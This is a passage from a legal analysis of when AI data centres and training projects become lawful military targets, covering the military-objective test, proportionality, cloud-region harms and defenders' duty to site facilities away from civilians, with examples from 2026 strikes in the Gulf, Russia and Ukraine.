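Under Schmitt's strict standard, an attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military ends, not just that it could convert it. He illustrates the rule with Ukraine's July 2026 drone attacks on two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. A warehouse holding ordinary electronic parts that might one day go into drones would remain civilian, while one that regularly sent parts to military users would be a target. By the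 same reasoning, a general-purpose model with no military customer would leave an AI facility civilian.

Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" much more broadly. They argue that states have long treated some civilian infrastructure, including oil refineries, as targets because of its design or latent military potential. On their reading, an exceptionally powerful computer might qualify because it could run battlefield simulations, even if the armed forces aren't using it. A contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends. But they add that a valuable computer may fail the second condition if the enemy has alternatives, and that nobody should presume data centres in general are targets.

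The broad reading could be used to argue for attacking almost any large AI data centre, since the chips that train a commercial model can also run a simulation. The second condition would then be almost the only protection for civilian sites. The strict reading preserves more of the distinction between civilian and military objects and is probably the better one. But a planner shouldn't assume that a rival will adopt it, because two professors at the US Military Academy have published an argument for the broad reading.

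An attacker also can't be sure that the training will succeed or that the armed forces will use the result. Suppose its analysts see a 60% chance of a militarily useful model, and a 50% chance that the armed forces would then adopt it during the war. The chance of both is 30%. The law sets no numerical threshold, but a commander who accepts these figures thinks military use probably won't happen, and can hardly claim to have concluded that it will. A MAIM attacker's decision rule doesn't require that conclusion. A 30% chance of a decisive weapon may be sufficient reason to strike if the attacker values stopping it highly enough.

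Better evidence of planned military use would include a signed agreement to deliver the model to a military command, tests of early versions in weapons systems, or officers working inside the project. A minister's speech calling AI decisive for national security would be much weaker evidence, because it wouldn't show what anyone planned to do with the particular model or building. A strike would be harder to justify in peacetime than during a war, because the attacker would have to predict a war as well as the model's part in it.

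The other motive for an attack under MAIM, the fear that developers will lose control of a dangerous AI, fits the test even less well. A rival that bombs a data centre for this reason is trying to prevent an accident. The risk may be serious, but averting it isn't a military advantage over the enemy's forces.

The United States takes a wider view of what contributes to military action, which could cover more AI companies. It includes objects that help an enemy sustain a war, such as oil exports that pay for it. Most states and commentators reject this view, because nearly every productive business helps to fund a war in some way. Even on the American view, an unfinished training run fits poorly, because it only costs money until someone sells the model. The same company's profitable cloud business would fit better. The United States also has reason to be careful with this argument, because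 an enemy could use it against American data centres. Moffett and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that the country has 45% of the world's more than 12,000 data centres.

### Doubt and military contracts

An attacker often won't know what a data centre does. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat an object as civilian, and under the US manual commanders are to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. But attackers are rarely certain, and Klonowska and Schmitt say that how much doubt they may accept depends on, among other things, how valuable the intended effect is, how likely they are to achieve it, how uncertain they are, and how much civilians would be harmed if they are wrong.

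A rival could argue that a strategic AI project is dangerous enough to justify acting on weaker evidence. The first of these factors gives that argument some support. The last counts against it if the project is in a shared cloud region, where a mistake would cut off thousands of customers with no part in the war. Klonowska and Schmitt also expect an attacker to be almost certain of future military use before relying on it. An attack launched with too little certainty is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

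Whether a data centre is a lawful target depends on whether the building itself serves the military, and its owner's contract with the armed forces is weak evidence of that. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, but Amazon alone has more than 900 data centres in over 50 countries. The rules for Pentagon contractors also make it less likely that a data centre in the Gulf stores military data, because contractors must keep such data in the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or an official authorises another location.

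A contract that assigns particular machines to the armed forces is much stronger evidence, and Alcala and Nasu seem to have this kind in mind. Iran's March list was based on a looser connection. According to SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, the Tasnim news agency declared American companies legitimate targets because they had supplied technology to Israel's military. Supplying technology can't make a company's sales office in Dubai a military objective.

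### The disagreement over the Gulf sites

Klonowska and Schmitt concluded in March that there was too little public information to judge whether Iran's attacks on Amazon were lawful. If the facilities had no military use, and future military use was not almost certain, the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects.

Moffett and Travers, both at Queen's University Belfast, go further in a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calling the attacks "likely war crimes". They cite much the same lack of evidence but count it against Iran. They also doubt that real military use would have made the strikes lawful, because a drone can't pick out the military servers in a shared building. They find too little information to judge the reported American and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran, but warn that such attacks risk being unlawful.

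Iran reportedly struck the data centres to identify their role, which makes the case for illegality fairly strong, because an attacker that is still trying to find out what a building does has not established that it is a military objective. The criminal charge is harder to prove, since prosecutors would need to show what Iranian commanders knew or believed when they ordered the strikes, and the commanders may have had intelligence that they never published.

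SMEX takes the broadest position, that data centres should never be lawful targets. Under current law they can be, because a data centre that runs targeting software for an army easily meets both conditions. SMEX seems to recognise this, since it also urges governments and companies to take precautions that keep data centres from becoming lawful targets. Its position is more convincing as a proposal for how states should behave, combined with its demand for a firewall between military and civilian computing.

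### How Russia and Ukraine justified their attacks

Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's data centres heavily in the autumn of 2026. In their article of 29 October, Milanovic and Schmitt examine four major questions of international law that these attacks raise. Both states are parties to Additional Protocol I, so its definition of a military objective binds them directly.

Russia has usually claimed that the Ukrainian military was using the building it attacked. Its Defence Ministry said that a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv had processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces (Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel*, 2026). Days later the ministry gave a slightly different reason for attacking the De Novo data centre, saying that the site was a main exchange point for internet traffic and handled information for the military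 (quoted in Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military*, 2026). On 10 October it said that Ukrainian forces had used a data centre of the commercial bank Ukrsibbank to collect, process and store intelligence (Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply Routes*, 2026).

If these claims are true, the data centres that held intelligence probably were military objectives. But the ministry gave no proof in these statements, and Fakti.bg's *Russia reports strike on Kiev data center and ship in Chelny Sea* notes that nothing independent confirms the bank site's military role. The claim about De Novo is also weak because internet traffic can often take a different route, so destroying one exchange point may give the attacker little. In the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*, a representative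 of a Ukrainian exchange point says Russia would have to strike about a hundred sites continuously to be effective.

The ministry was vaguer about four other commercial data centres. Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026) quotes it as calling them "important strategic facilities" of Ukraine's armed forces. That description leaves out what the buildings contributed to military action and what Russia gained by damaging them.

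Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, rejected Russia's justification. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*, he describes the data infrastructure as crucial to civilians because it carries missile and drone warnings, and says, "It is not a military target." This is a strong point about civilian harm, but a building that carries these warnings would still lose its civilian status if the military also used it. One of the Russian attacks killed four people in a Kyiv business district, and another disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households.

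Ukraine appears to have used a similar argument about military customers before. In April 2024 hackers with reported links to its security service wiped a Russian data centre that stored files for more than 10,000 organisations involved in the military industry. *Ukrainan hakkerit tuhosivat Venäjän suuren datakeskuksen*, a Finnish report by Verkkouutiset, describes a message, apparently left by the hackers, telling the operator that working for Russia's defence ministry made it a lawful target. This argument is stronger than one based on a contract for work done elsewhere, because the military companies' files were at least in the data centre. But their presence there doesn't show that each customer's files contributed to military action.

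President Zelenskyy justified the October 2026 drone strikes mainly as retaliation. After the first attack on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, he said Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres (Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says second data centre hit by drone attack* (2026)). Retaliation doesn't legally justify hitting a civilian object, because Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects, meaning otherwise unlawful attacks intended to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Ukraine would have to show that each data centre met the test for a lawful target, whatever Russia had done.

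The strikes may also have had a military purpose. According to Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, which relays a Politico article, they aimed to disrupt military planning and communications. Zelenskyy said he couldn't share all the details, so Ukraine may have unpublished evidence. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told Politico that the data centre attacks probably violated the law of armed conflict. Another expert, Kubo Mačák, was more cautious and said a site might be a lawful target if it stored military intelligence or powered military AI.

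The first Yandex strike came close to the difficult case of a civilian AI project. The Sasovo data centre housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its YandexGPT model, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*. Ukrainian outlet UNN's *A blow to Putin’s digital empire* says that another strike on 11 October hit the third, in Vladimir, and that all three stopped working. Kyiv hasn't said that it meant to halt AI training, and the published accounts don't show that Russia's military was using or had ordered the model. The supercomputers therefore remain civilian on Schmitt's strict reading of purpose. Alcala and Nasu's reading might make them military objectives, especially since sanctions make advanced chips hard for Russia to replace and leave it few alternatives.

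The data centre at Sasovo may not have been the target. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports that it stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. If Ukraine was aiming at the factory, damage to a civilian data centre on the same site would legally be incidental harm. The factory's military work wouldn't make the data centre a lawful target, because each object must be assessed separately.

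Ukraine also struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, according to Mint's *Decoded*. An unfinished data centre isn't processing anything, so Ukraine would have to justify the strike by the building's purpose, meaning its intended future use. Sberbank is developing a rival to YandexGPT, but that doesn't show that Russia's military was going to use this building.

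Zelenskyy said another benefit of the attacks was that social networks had become less "toxic". UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, another summary of the Politico article, explains that hosting bots or propaganda accounts doesn't by itself make a data centre a lawful target. Researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation.

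### The argument over "dual-use"

In *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (2025), Hathaway, Khan and Revkin object to militaries justifying attacks by calling civilian buildings "dual-use". They accept that the law has no such category and that many objects now given this label have long been lawful targets. But they worry that the label casts suspicion on things civilians need and makes militaries more willing to attack them, even when the evidence of military use is poor.

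One example is a building near Raqqa, Syria, that the US-led coalition bombed in March 2017. The coalition described it as an intelligence headquarters and weapons store used only by the Islamic State group, and said no civilians had been harmed. Human Rights Watch found that displaced families had been living there and documented at least 40 civilian deaths. The coalition later admitted it had killed 40 civilians and changed its description of the target to a "militant multifunctional center".

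Alcala and Nasu also call the term misleading, but for a different reason. They argue that under the law an object either is a military objective or isn't, so continued civilian use doesn't protect one that meets the test. Schmitt adds that calling an object "critical" or "essential" doesn't affect whether it is a lawful target.

This reply is right about the law, under which holding a hospital's records does not make a data centre immune. It doesn't answer the main complaint of Hathaway and her colleagues, who agree that the law is binary. Their evidence is about militaries that claim to have met the test when the facts are doubtful or wrong. Russia's statements about Ukrainian data centres raise the same concern, because outsiders cannot check them.

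The binary rule also makes factual mistakes more harmful. An attacker that wrongly believes a shared building is processing military intelligence will treat the whole building as a target, although thousands of civilian customers may depend on it. Hathaway and colleagues distinguish objects such as bridges, which can serve both civilians and soldiers, from an apartment block that becomes dual-use because fighters store weapons in it. A commercial data centre is safer if attackers treat it like the apartment block, because they then need evidence of what is happening inside that building. Hathaway and colleagues also recommend that militaries collect better information before attacking, which would be especially difficult for data centres because cloud companies rarely reveal which customers use which buildings.

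## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even when a data centre is a military objective, an attacker must still consider the harm to civilians, because the proportionality rule can forbid an attack on a lawful target. The legal protection a project gets from its civilian surroundings therefore depends on which harms the attacker must count. Lawyers disagree about several harms that matter greatly for data centres.

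### The terms of the rule

The rule forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. "Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to what the attacker knew beforehand. In the *Galić* case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. A commander who reasonably foresaw two deaths has not broken the rule just because twenty people die. But attackers must cancel or suspend a strike if, after ordering it, they come to expect disproportionate effects, as Morais Figueiredo (2026) points out in *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*.

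The attacker has to consider civilian deaths, injuries and damage together, so several moderate harms can make a strike unlawful. Lost income and inconvenience don't count as harm in this assessment. The attacker also can't count a banking outage as a military advantage, even if it welcomes the outage.

The advantage must be "concrete and direct", a stricter requirement than the "definite" advantage that helps make an object a target. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes this to mean substantial and relatively close, and disregards gains that would appear only in the long term. Under the US manual, the advantage must not be hypothetical or speculative, but it need not be immediate. Several states declared when they joined the Protocol that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole. On that reading, the advantage of a raid on one of three data centres can include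 its contribution to a plan to hit all three.

No number defines "excessive" harm, and a fixed ratio would not work because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose a legal adviser set a limit of five civilian deaths for every military data centre destroyed. Five deaths might not be excessive for a data centre used to direct air strikes, but they almost certainly would be for one that holds a backup of last year's maps. Counting damaged objects doesn't solve the problem either. Morais Figueiredo argues that the weighing has to be qualitative as well as numerical, with special attention to objects whose loss would affect civilians most severely. For example, losing one controller at a water pumping station could harm civilians more than losing a thousand office servers.

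Reasonable commanders can disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the expected harm was "clearly" excessive. An attack can therefore break the proportionality rule without being a crime the court could punish.

### Civilian servers inside the target

Suppose an army runs its targeting software on one floor of a commercial data centre and banks rent the other floors. Most lawyers would accept that the whole building is a military objective. International judges have reasoned similarly about a bridge, in the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Prlić* appeal, and a power station, in an award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, both of which served civilians as well as soldiers. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must count the loss of the banks'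 servers as civilian harm.

According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel hold that an indivisible object is a target in its entirety, so damage to its civilian parts doesn't count in the proportionality assessment. We can call this the whole-building view. An object is indivisible if an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. Most data centres would probably qualify against a missile or a large drone, since fire can spread between floors.

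In the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025), Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier trace the whole-building view to the military manuals of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Denmark. The manuals may be weaker support than this list suggests, because a manual can classify an entire bridge as a target without instructing commanders to ignore the people who need to cross it.

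The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also accepts that the building is a target, but says the attacker must count the expected damage to its civilian parts and take feasible steps to reduce it. Klonowska and Schmitt say these parts would include any servers that the attacker could identify as used only by civilians. The attacker might have to hit only the military floor, or use hackers to cut off the army's access, if either method was feasible and gave the same advantage.

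Kolb and Germanier favour the ICRC view, partly because cyberattacks rarely seem capable of blast-like harm to people or property outside the target. They know of only two that did, both at steel plants, whereas the CyberPeace Institute has counted 510 disruptive cyberattacks on Ukraine and 187 on Russia during their war. If attackers had to count only harm outside the target, proportionality would hardly ever restrain cyberattacks. The argument is weaker for missiles, which often harm people and property nearby. Supporters of the whole-building view could also reply that an army would otherwise gain legal protection for its computers just by renting out the spare floors.

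Two other positions would give civilian servers more protection. Schmitt himself thinks the rest of the building stays civilian if an attacker can identify and precisely strike only the part in military use. Alcala and Nasu argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* that lawyers must assess a data centre's building, servers and data as separate objects. If a bank's rack of servers is a separate object, destroying it damages a civilian object even if the building is a military objective. But Klonowska and Schmitt treat the building and its servers as one military objective, because the servers are probably fixed to the building and networked together.

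Under the whole-building view, civilian servers in the same building add no legal protection, however many there are. Damage to homes and shops outside still counts as civilian harm, as do deaths and injuries among civilians inside, such as technicians and cleaners. A project therefore gains more legal protection from having people nearby than from sharing a building with civilian machines, but only because an attack could kill those people. A Chinese planner should assume that American lawyers would give no weight to the other customers' servers, while an American planner would have to find out which view China's lawyers take.

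### Staff, data and services

Strikes on data centres can do great damage while killing very few people. Ukraine's attack on the Yandex data centre in Sasovo injured no one but temporarily shut the site down and disrupted other companies that used it, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Interfax-Ukraine, summarising a *Scientific American* article, reports that employees of the hosting company MiroHost were in a shelter elsewhere when a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September. In such cases the legal argument is mostly about harm to machines, data and services.

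Technicians are the easiest category because a cloud company's employees are civilians, even if some of its customers are armies, so an attacker must count harm to them. UNIDIR raises the possibility that some staff at a mixed data centre could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. That might apply to an engineer adjusting a targeting model during a battle, but would be hard to argue for someone replacing a cooling pump. An attacker can put fewer people at risk by choosing when to strike. Schmitt thinks this may be why Ukraine struck the Wildberries warehouses early in the morning, though eight employees still died.

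Lost data is more controversial because the rule covers damage to civilian *objects*. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary describes an object as something visible and tangible, which data isn't. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, took the same view. Critics answer that deleting a country's pension or medical records could hurt its people more than burning down an office. UNIDIR's study of national positions (2026) finds both narrow and broad interpretations among states. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, an exercise about deleting various kinds of data, focuses on the same question.

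The restrictive interpretation also constrains attackers. Some would like to treat military data as a target in itself, but the definition of a military objective covers only objects, and under this interpretation data is not an object. A government that calls an enemy's targeting data an object would find it hard to deny that a hospital's records are objects too.

The dispute matters most for a strike on a shared building. On the whole-building view, the attacker doesn't count the civilian servers, or the data on them if data isn't an object. The permanent loss of a hospital's records would then count only if someone foreseeably became ill or died because of it. On the ICRC view, the destroyed servers count, but as hardware they may be worth far less than the data they held.

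Lawyers agree that inconvenience doesn't count as civilian harm. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their banking data. An attacker could leave this out of the assessment unless it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. They say the law is unsettled on whether a system's loss of function can ever count as harm when it causes no physical harm. Kolb and Germanier note that the Tallinn Manual's experts were willing to include it in some circumstances.

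The Yandex outages show how a single event can cause both inconvenience and injury. They affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026). Being unable to book a taxi is an inconvenience, but a person with diabetes could be injured if their monitor stopped working, and an attacker that could foresee this would have to count that injury as civilian harm.

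### Effects that spread through a cloud region

An attacker must also count deaths, injuries and damage that it can reasonably foresee happening later and some distance away, which lawyers call reverberating effects. Morais Figueiredo sees a growing consensus that these effects count even if nobody can predict their exact scale, although states' practice is neither transparent nor consistent. Schmitt considers the outer limits of the obligation unclear.

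Civilians can die when an attack disables computing services. In June 2024, a cyberattack disabled systems that London hospitals used for diagnosis and treatment, causing 14 cases of moderate harm and one death, according to Kolb and Germanier. Losing a region of a commercial cloud could harm more people, because one region may serve many hospitals. The people affected may also live in countries with no part in the war. DIESL's data suggest that organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex's mail and domain name services.

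Such effects are difficult to foresee because cloud companies are secretive and, according to ICT4Peace, route work among sites depending on demand and speed. But attackers must try to obtain enough information for a sound assessment, and what counts as foreseeable changes with experience. After the Gulf outages of March 2026, any competent military adviser should foresee that a strike on a commercial cloud region could interrupt banking. To expect deaths, the adviser would need more specific knowledge, such as that a particular hospital relies on the region and has no working backup.

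A defending state could supply that knowledge. If it told a rival that a particular region ran an ambulance service, the rival would find it harder to leave those patients out of its estimate of civilian harm. The same information would help a hacker or an attacker that wanted to cause suffering, so a government would have good reason to keep it secret.

### What the law on power grids adds

Lawyers have much more experience with electricity than with cloud computing. A power failure can stop hospital care, water purification, sewage treatment and emergency response, and Schmitt says an attacker must count the foreseeable deaths and illnesses that result. In Associated Press' *Here's what international law says about striking energy facilities in war* (2026), David Crane, a former chief prosecutor of the UN's Special Court for Sierra Leone, says an army may attack a power grid if the attack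 "directly affects a valid military target" and doesn't cause excessive civilian casualties. The ICRC regards the parts of an energy system that provide essential services to civilians as civilian objects in principle. ICRC (2023) notes that the law also protects the civilians who run and repair these parts.

The most important recent precedent concerns Russia's missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. In 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and General Valery Gerasimov. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed against civilian objects, and added that even if some installations were military objectives, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. A warrant isn't a conviction, and Russia says it hits energy facilities that support Ukraine's military industry and armed forces.

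The precedent is an imperfect guide to an attack on one substation that supplies an AI campus. *Targeting Through Deprivation* (Bodescu and Petrache, 2026) bases its case against Russia on a nationwide, systematic campaign timed for winter. In February 2026 the temperature in Kyiv was around minus 20 degrees Celsius. Cutting off one district for two days in mild weather, with the hospital's generators running, would be far easier to justify.

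Proportionality also depends on the state of the rest of the grid. Human Rights Watch (2026) urges attackers to consider which infrastructure has already been destroyed, because damage to a small part of a connected system can have serious effects. A strike that would have been proportionate in the first week of a war may be excessive once the enemy has no spare transformers left.

Sources disagree about how the whole-building view applies to a power station. Kolb and Germanier's version excludes the consequences of ending the target's civilian use, and they include the deaths of hospital patients among those consequences. Klonowska and Schmitt say that an attacker must count such deaths on either view. The US manual supports them. In almost the same example, it requires an attacker to consider deaths expected very soon after a connected hospital loses power. For electricity, the two views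 are therefore probably closer than their labels suggest.

### The same facility on three sites

Suppose an AI facility runs a targeting model for an army at war, which makes it a lawful target. An attacker plans to destroy it with one missile. The facility could be on a remote site with its own power supply, inside a commercial cloud building, or beside housing and a substation that also feeds a hospital. In the third case, the attacker expects the blast to disable the substation too.

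| Expected harm | Remote site | Cloud building | Beside housing | Whole-building view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian staff killed or injured | 4 | 10 | 4 | Counts | Counts |
| Residents killed or injured | 0 | 0 | 15 | Counts | Counts |
| Patients who die when services or power fail | 0 | 2 | 5 | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Homes damaged | 0 | 0 | 20 | Counts | Counts |
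| Civilian servers destroyed in the building | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Civilian databases lost for good | 0 | 40 | 0 | Doesn't count | Counts if data is an object |
| People unable to pay for things for three days | 0 | 300,000 | 0 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count unless physical harm follows |

If the attacker can foresee the patients' deaths, it has to count 4 casualties at the remote site, 12 in the cloud building and 24 beside the housing. The two views differ only over the cloud building, where under the ICRC view the attacker also has to count 2,000 servers and perhaps 40 databases. The largest figure in the table, the 300,000 people who can't pay, has no legal weight by itself under either view.

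A stricter version of the whole-building view would also ignore the loss of the building's civilian services. It would leave out the two patients in the cloud case, reducing the total there to 10. It would still count the five patients at the site beside housing, because the missile is aimed at the AI facility and the substation is a neighbouring object. If the attacker aimed at the substation instead, a lawyer who held this stricter view could try to exclude those five patients, but the US manual's hospital example suggests that they should still be counted.

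Attacking only the substation might harm just the five patients and spare the residents and staff. An attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage must pick the one expected to endanger civilians least. But attacking the substation would often offer a smaller advantage, since the facility may have generators and a transformer is easier to replace than thousands of scarce chips. The attacker could therefore argue that the two targets don't offer a similar advantage and attack the facility, even though this would kill more people.

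Whether a strike would be lawful depends on the expected military advantage as well as these totals. Twenty-four casualties might not be excessive if the model was directing hundreds of attacks a day and the army had nothing to replace it, while four might be excessive if another site could take over within minutes.

### Whether backup copies reduce the advantage

In *Clouds of war*, UNIDIR says an attacker must assess the military advantage of attacking a data centre without regard to any spare copies or capacity elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt, by contrast, think backups make the advantage of destroying one copy small.

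The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because UNIDIR is discussing whether a data centre is a military objective, whereas Klonowska and Schmitt consider backups only when weighing military advantage against civilian harm. They would conflict if someone also applied UNIDIR's rule to that weighing, since an attacker could then treat the tenth copy of a file as though it were the only one.

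On proportionality, Klonowska and Schmitt have a better argument than the reasonable one for ignoring backups. If backups count, an army with three copies could claim that destroying any one of them achieves nothing, which would make each site harder to attack lawfully because the others existed. Judging an attack as a whole already addresses this problem. An attacker with a realistic plan to destroy all three copies can count the advantage of the complete operation, but must also count the civilian harm at all three sites. An attacker that can reach only one copy doesn't anticipate that advantage and shouldn't claim it.

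Redundancy also reduces the harm to civilians. MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia before the strike on its Kyiv data centre. The strike destroyed the site but affected only about one in 20 of its customers. An attacker that knew about such arrangements could expect much less harm than if every customer were affected. To be consistent, an attacker that counts civilian backups when estimating harm must also count military backups, which reduce the advantage of the strike.

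According to DIESL, Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, while Russia's policies and Western sanctions concentrated such work inside Russia. Similar strikes on the two countries could therefore cause quite different amounts of civilian harm.

AI projects complicate the matter because backing up data doesn't replace the chips needed for computing. If the armed forces have no other site with enough chips to continue a training run, destroying the first one may delay them by months even though copies of the partly trained model survive. An attacker would have to estimate what the enemy could do the day after losing the building, which depends only partly on how many copies were saved.

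### A project that might decide the war

MAIM's reasoning seems to make this weighing simpler. Civilian harm is "excessive" only relative to the military advantage of an attack. The argument is that stopping a decisive weapon would be worth more than any other military gain, so almost any number of civilian deaths would be proportionate.

Suppose an analyst scores destroying an ammunition depot at 20 and preventing a war-winning AI at 10,000, but sees only a 1% chance that a particular training run will produce one. The expected value of stopping the run is then 100, five times the depot's score. However small the probability, a high enough score for preventing the AI would outweigh the depot, and an attacker could use this reasoning to justify levelling a neighbourhood to stop almost any large training run.

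Because the military advantage must be concrete and direct, an attacker can't count a speculative gain, even at 1% of its value. Commanders may act under uncertainty, since missiles miss and intelligence is imperfect. But a commander bombing an ammunition depot knows that the ammunition exists and that the enemy fires it, while someone bombing an unfinished training run has only a forecast that the model will succeed and reach the battlefield before the war ends.

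Much of what the attacker hopes to gain, such as preventing an AI accident, isn't military and can't be weighed against civilian harm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake. A government afraid of a rival's superintelligence might claim that its survival is at stake too, but the court did not create a general exception to proportionality, and a threat that depends on an unfinished model would be a weak reason to create one.

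The argument is much stronger against a finished system. If a model in one building is directing the enemy's missiles during a war, and no other site can run it, destroying the building offers a concrete, direct and very large advantage. The rule could then permit considerable civilian harm. According to the Red Cross's commentary, incidental losses should never be extensive, but many military lawyers reject this because the treaty prohibits only *excessive* harm. An attacker that shares their view might lawfully strike the site beside housing in the three-site example, and perhaps one with many more neighbours.

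Even a huge military advantage wouldn't release the attacker from its duty to take precautions. If a cyberattack could keep the model offline for as long as a missile strike would, with less danger to nearby civilians, the attacker would have to choose the cyberattack.

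## Judging the defender's choice and the human-shield charge

A state that puts its AI work among civilians has legal duties of its own, however an attacker behaves. Critics may accuse it of failing to take passive precautions or of using human shields, and they often confuse the two because the same building can prompt both accusations. A state fails to take precautions if it could practicably have protected its civilians better and didn't, even if only through carelessness. It uses human shields only if it intends to use civilians' presence to prevent an attack. Using human shields is a war crime for which officials can go to prison, while only the state is responsible for a failure to take precautions.

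### The duty to protect one's own civilians

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I gives parties to a conflict three duties, which apply "to the maximum extent feasible". They must try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid putting those objectives in or close to crowded areas, and take whatever other precautions are needed. In practice, these other precautions include shelters, warning systems, fire-fighting and evacuation plans. Customary rules 22 to 24 contain the same duties, so these duties also bind states outside the Protocol. Rule 22 is the general duty to protect civilians, rule 23 covers the location of military objectives, and rule 24 covers moving civilians away from them.

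These rules protect objects as well as people. If an army rents half of a commercial data centre that also houses banks' servers, its government has to consider moving either the army's servers or the banks' out, even if nobody lives nearby. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) examines the defender's duty for digital infrastructure, starting from the basic requirement to keep military installations away from civilians.

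A state's duties to remove civilians and take other precautions cover all civilians under its control, whatever their nationality. Switzerland and the ICRC's *State Expert Meeting on International Humanitarian Law*, a background paper for government experts, gives the example of an army that has captured an enemy city and expects a counterattack. That army has to protect the residents, even though they are citizens of the state trying to retake the city.

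These rules are harder to apply to foreign cloud regions. The Israeli military reportedly stored intelligence in a Dutch data centre, but Israel doesn't control Dutch civilians, and the Netherlands, which does, wasn't a party to the conflict. The duty to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas also covers civilians outside a state's control, so it is probably the clearest restriction on an army that rents computing abroad.

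Article 58 binds states, not companies. SMEX wants data centre operators and their tenants to take precautions too, but a government would have to impose these by regulation or write them into its military contracts.

### What counts as feasible

States argued about the word "feasible" when they joined the Protocol. According to Quéguiner's *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, the United Kingdom first took it to mean whatever was practicable in all the circumstances, including those relevant to military success. This seemed to let armies put their own interests first. The UK later added humanitarian considerations, and Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same reading. A defender therefore has to weigh the danger to its civilians against cost, time and military need.

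Suppose a government can build a military AI facility near a city for $10 billion or in an unpopulated area for $10.5 billion, with the same completion date. The law sets no cost threshold, but an extra 5% would hardly make the remote site impracticable. If the remote site would take three years longer and the country was already under attack, the government would have a much better case for building near the city. It would still have to provide shelters and plan evacuations there.

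Geography can also limit what is feasible. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland opposed the duty most strongly, because most of its people live in the valleys its army would have to defend. A city-state such as Singapore could make a similar argument about data centres today, but the United States and China would find it hard to claim they had nowhere else to build.

### Decisions made in peacetime

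Lawyers can disagree about whether any of this applies before a war. Article 58 is addressed to "the Parties to the conflict", and a state at peace isn't one. But Quéguiner holds that the duty about location covers fixed military sites in peace as well as war, and that Article 58 requires states to spend money and make plans in peacetime. Gabija Grigaitė reaches a similar conclusion on the ICRC's blog, pointing out that the treaties contain other peacetime duties, such as teaching the law to soldiers. However, the duty to teach expressly applies in both peace and war. Article 58 has no such wording, so a government could argue that the drafters left peacetime out on purpose.

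The practical argument for the wider reading is stronger. Unlike an army's trucks, a gigawatt campus cannot be moved out of a town when war begins, so a duty about location that applied only once fighting began would do almost nothing about large fixed sites. Even on the narrow reading, a government would have to start protecting the people beside its military data centre at that point, with whatever options its earlier decisions had left. A planner should therefore treat the duty as already in force, especially since Klonowska and Schmitt expect peacetime choices of site to determine much of the wartime risk.

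Grigaitė examines one such choice, Lithuania's plan for a brigade-level training area at Kapčiamiestis, close to Poland and Belarus. The armed forces reportedly compared seven sites on criteria including population density, strategic position and the availability of state land. The chosen site contains twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. However, the explanatory note to the draft law appears to count only residents inside the boundary. It gives no figures for the surrounding communities and doesn't mention how close the site is to important power, water or medical facilities. Parliament added environmental provisions to the law before adopting it, but nobody added the missing information to the note. Grigaitė objects that the note makes it impossible to tell whether the government fully considered its duties, though she doesn't accuse Lithuania of breaking the law.

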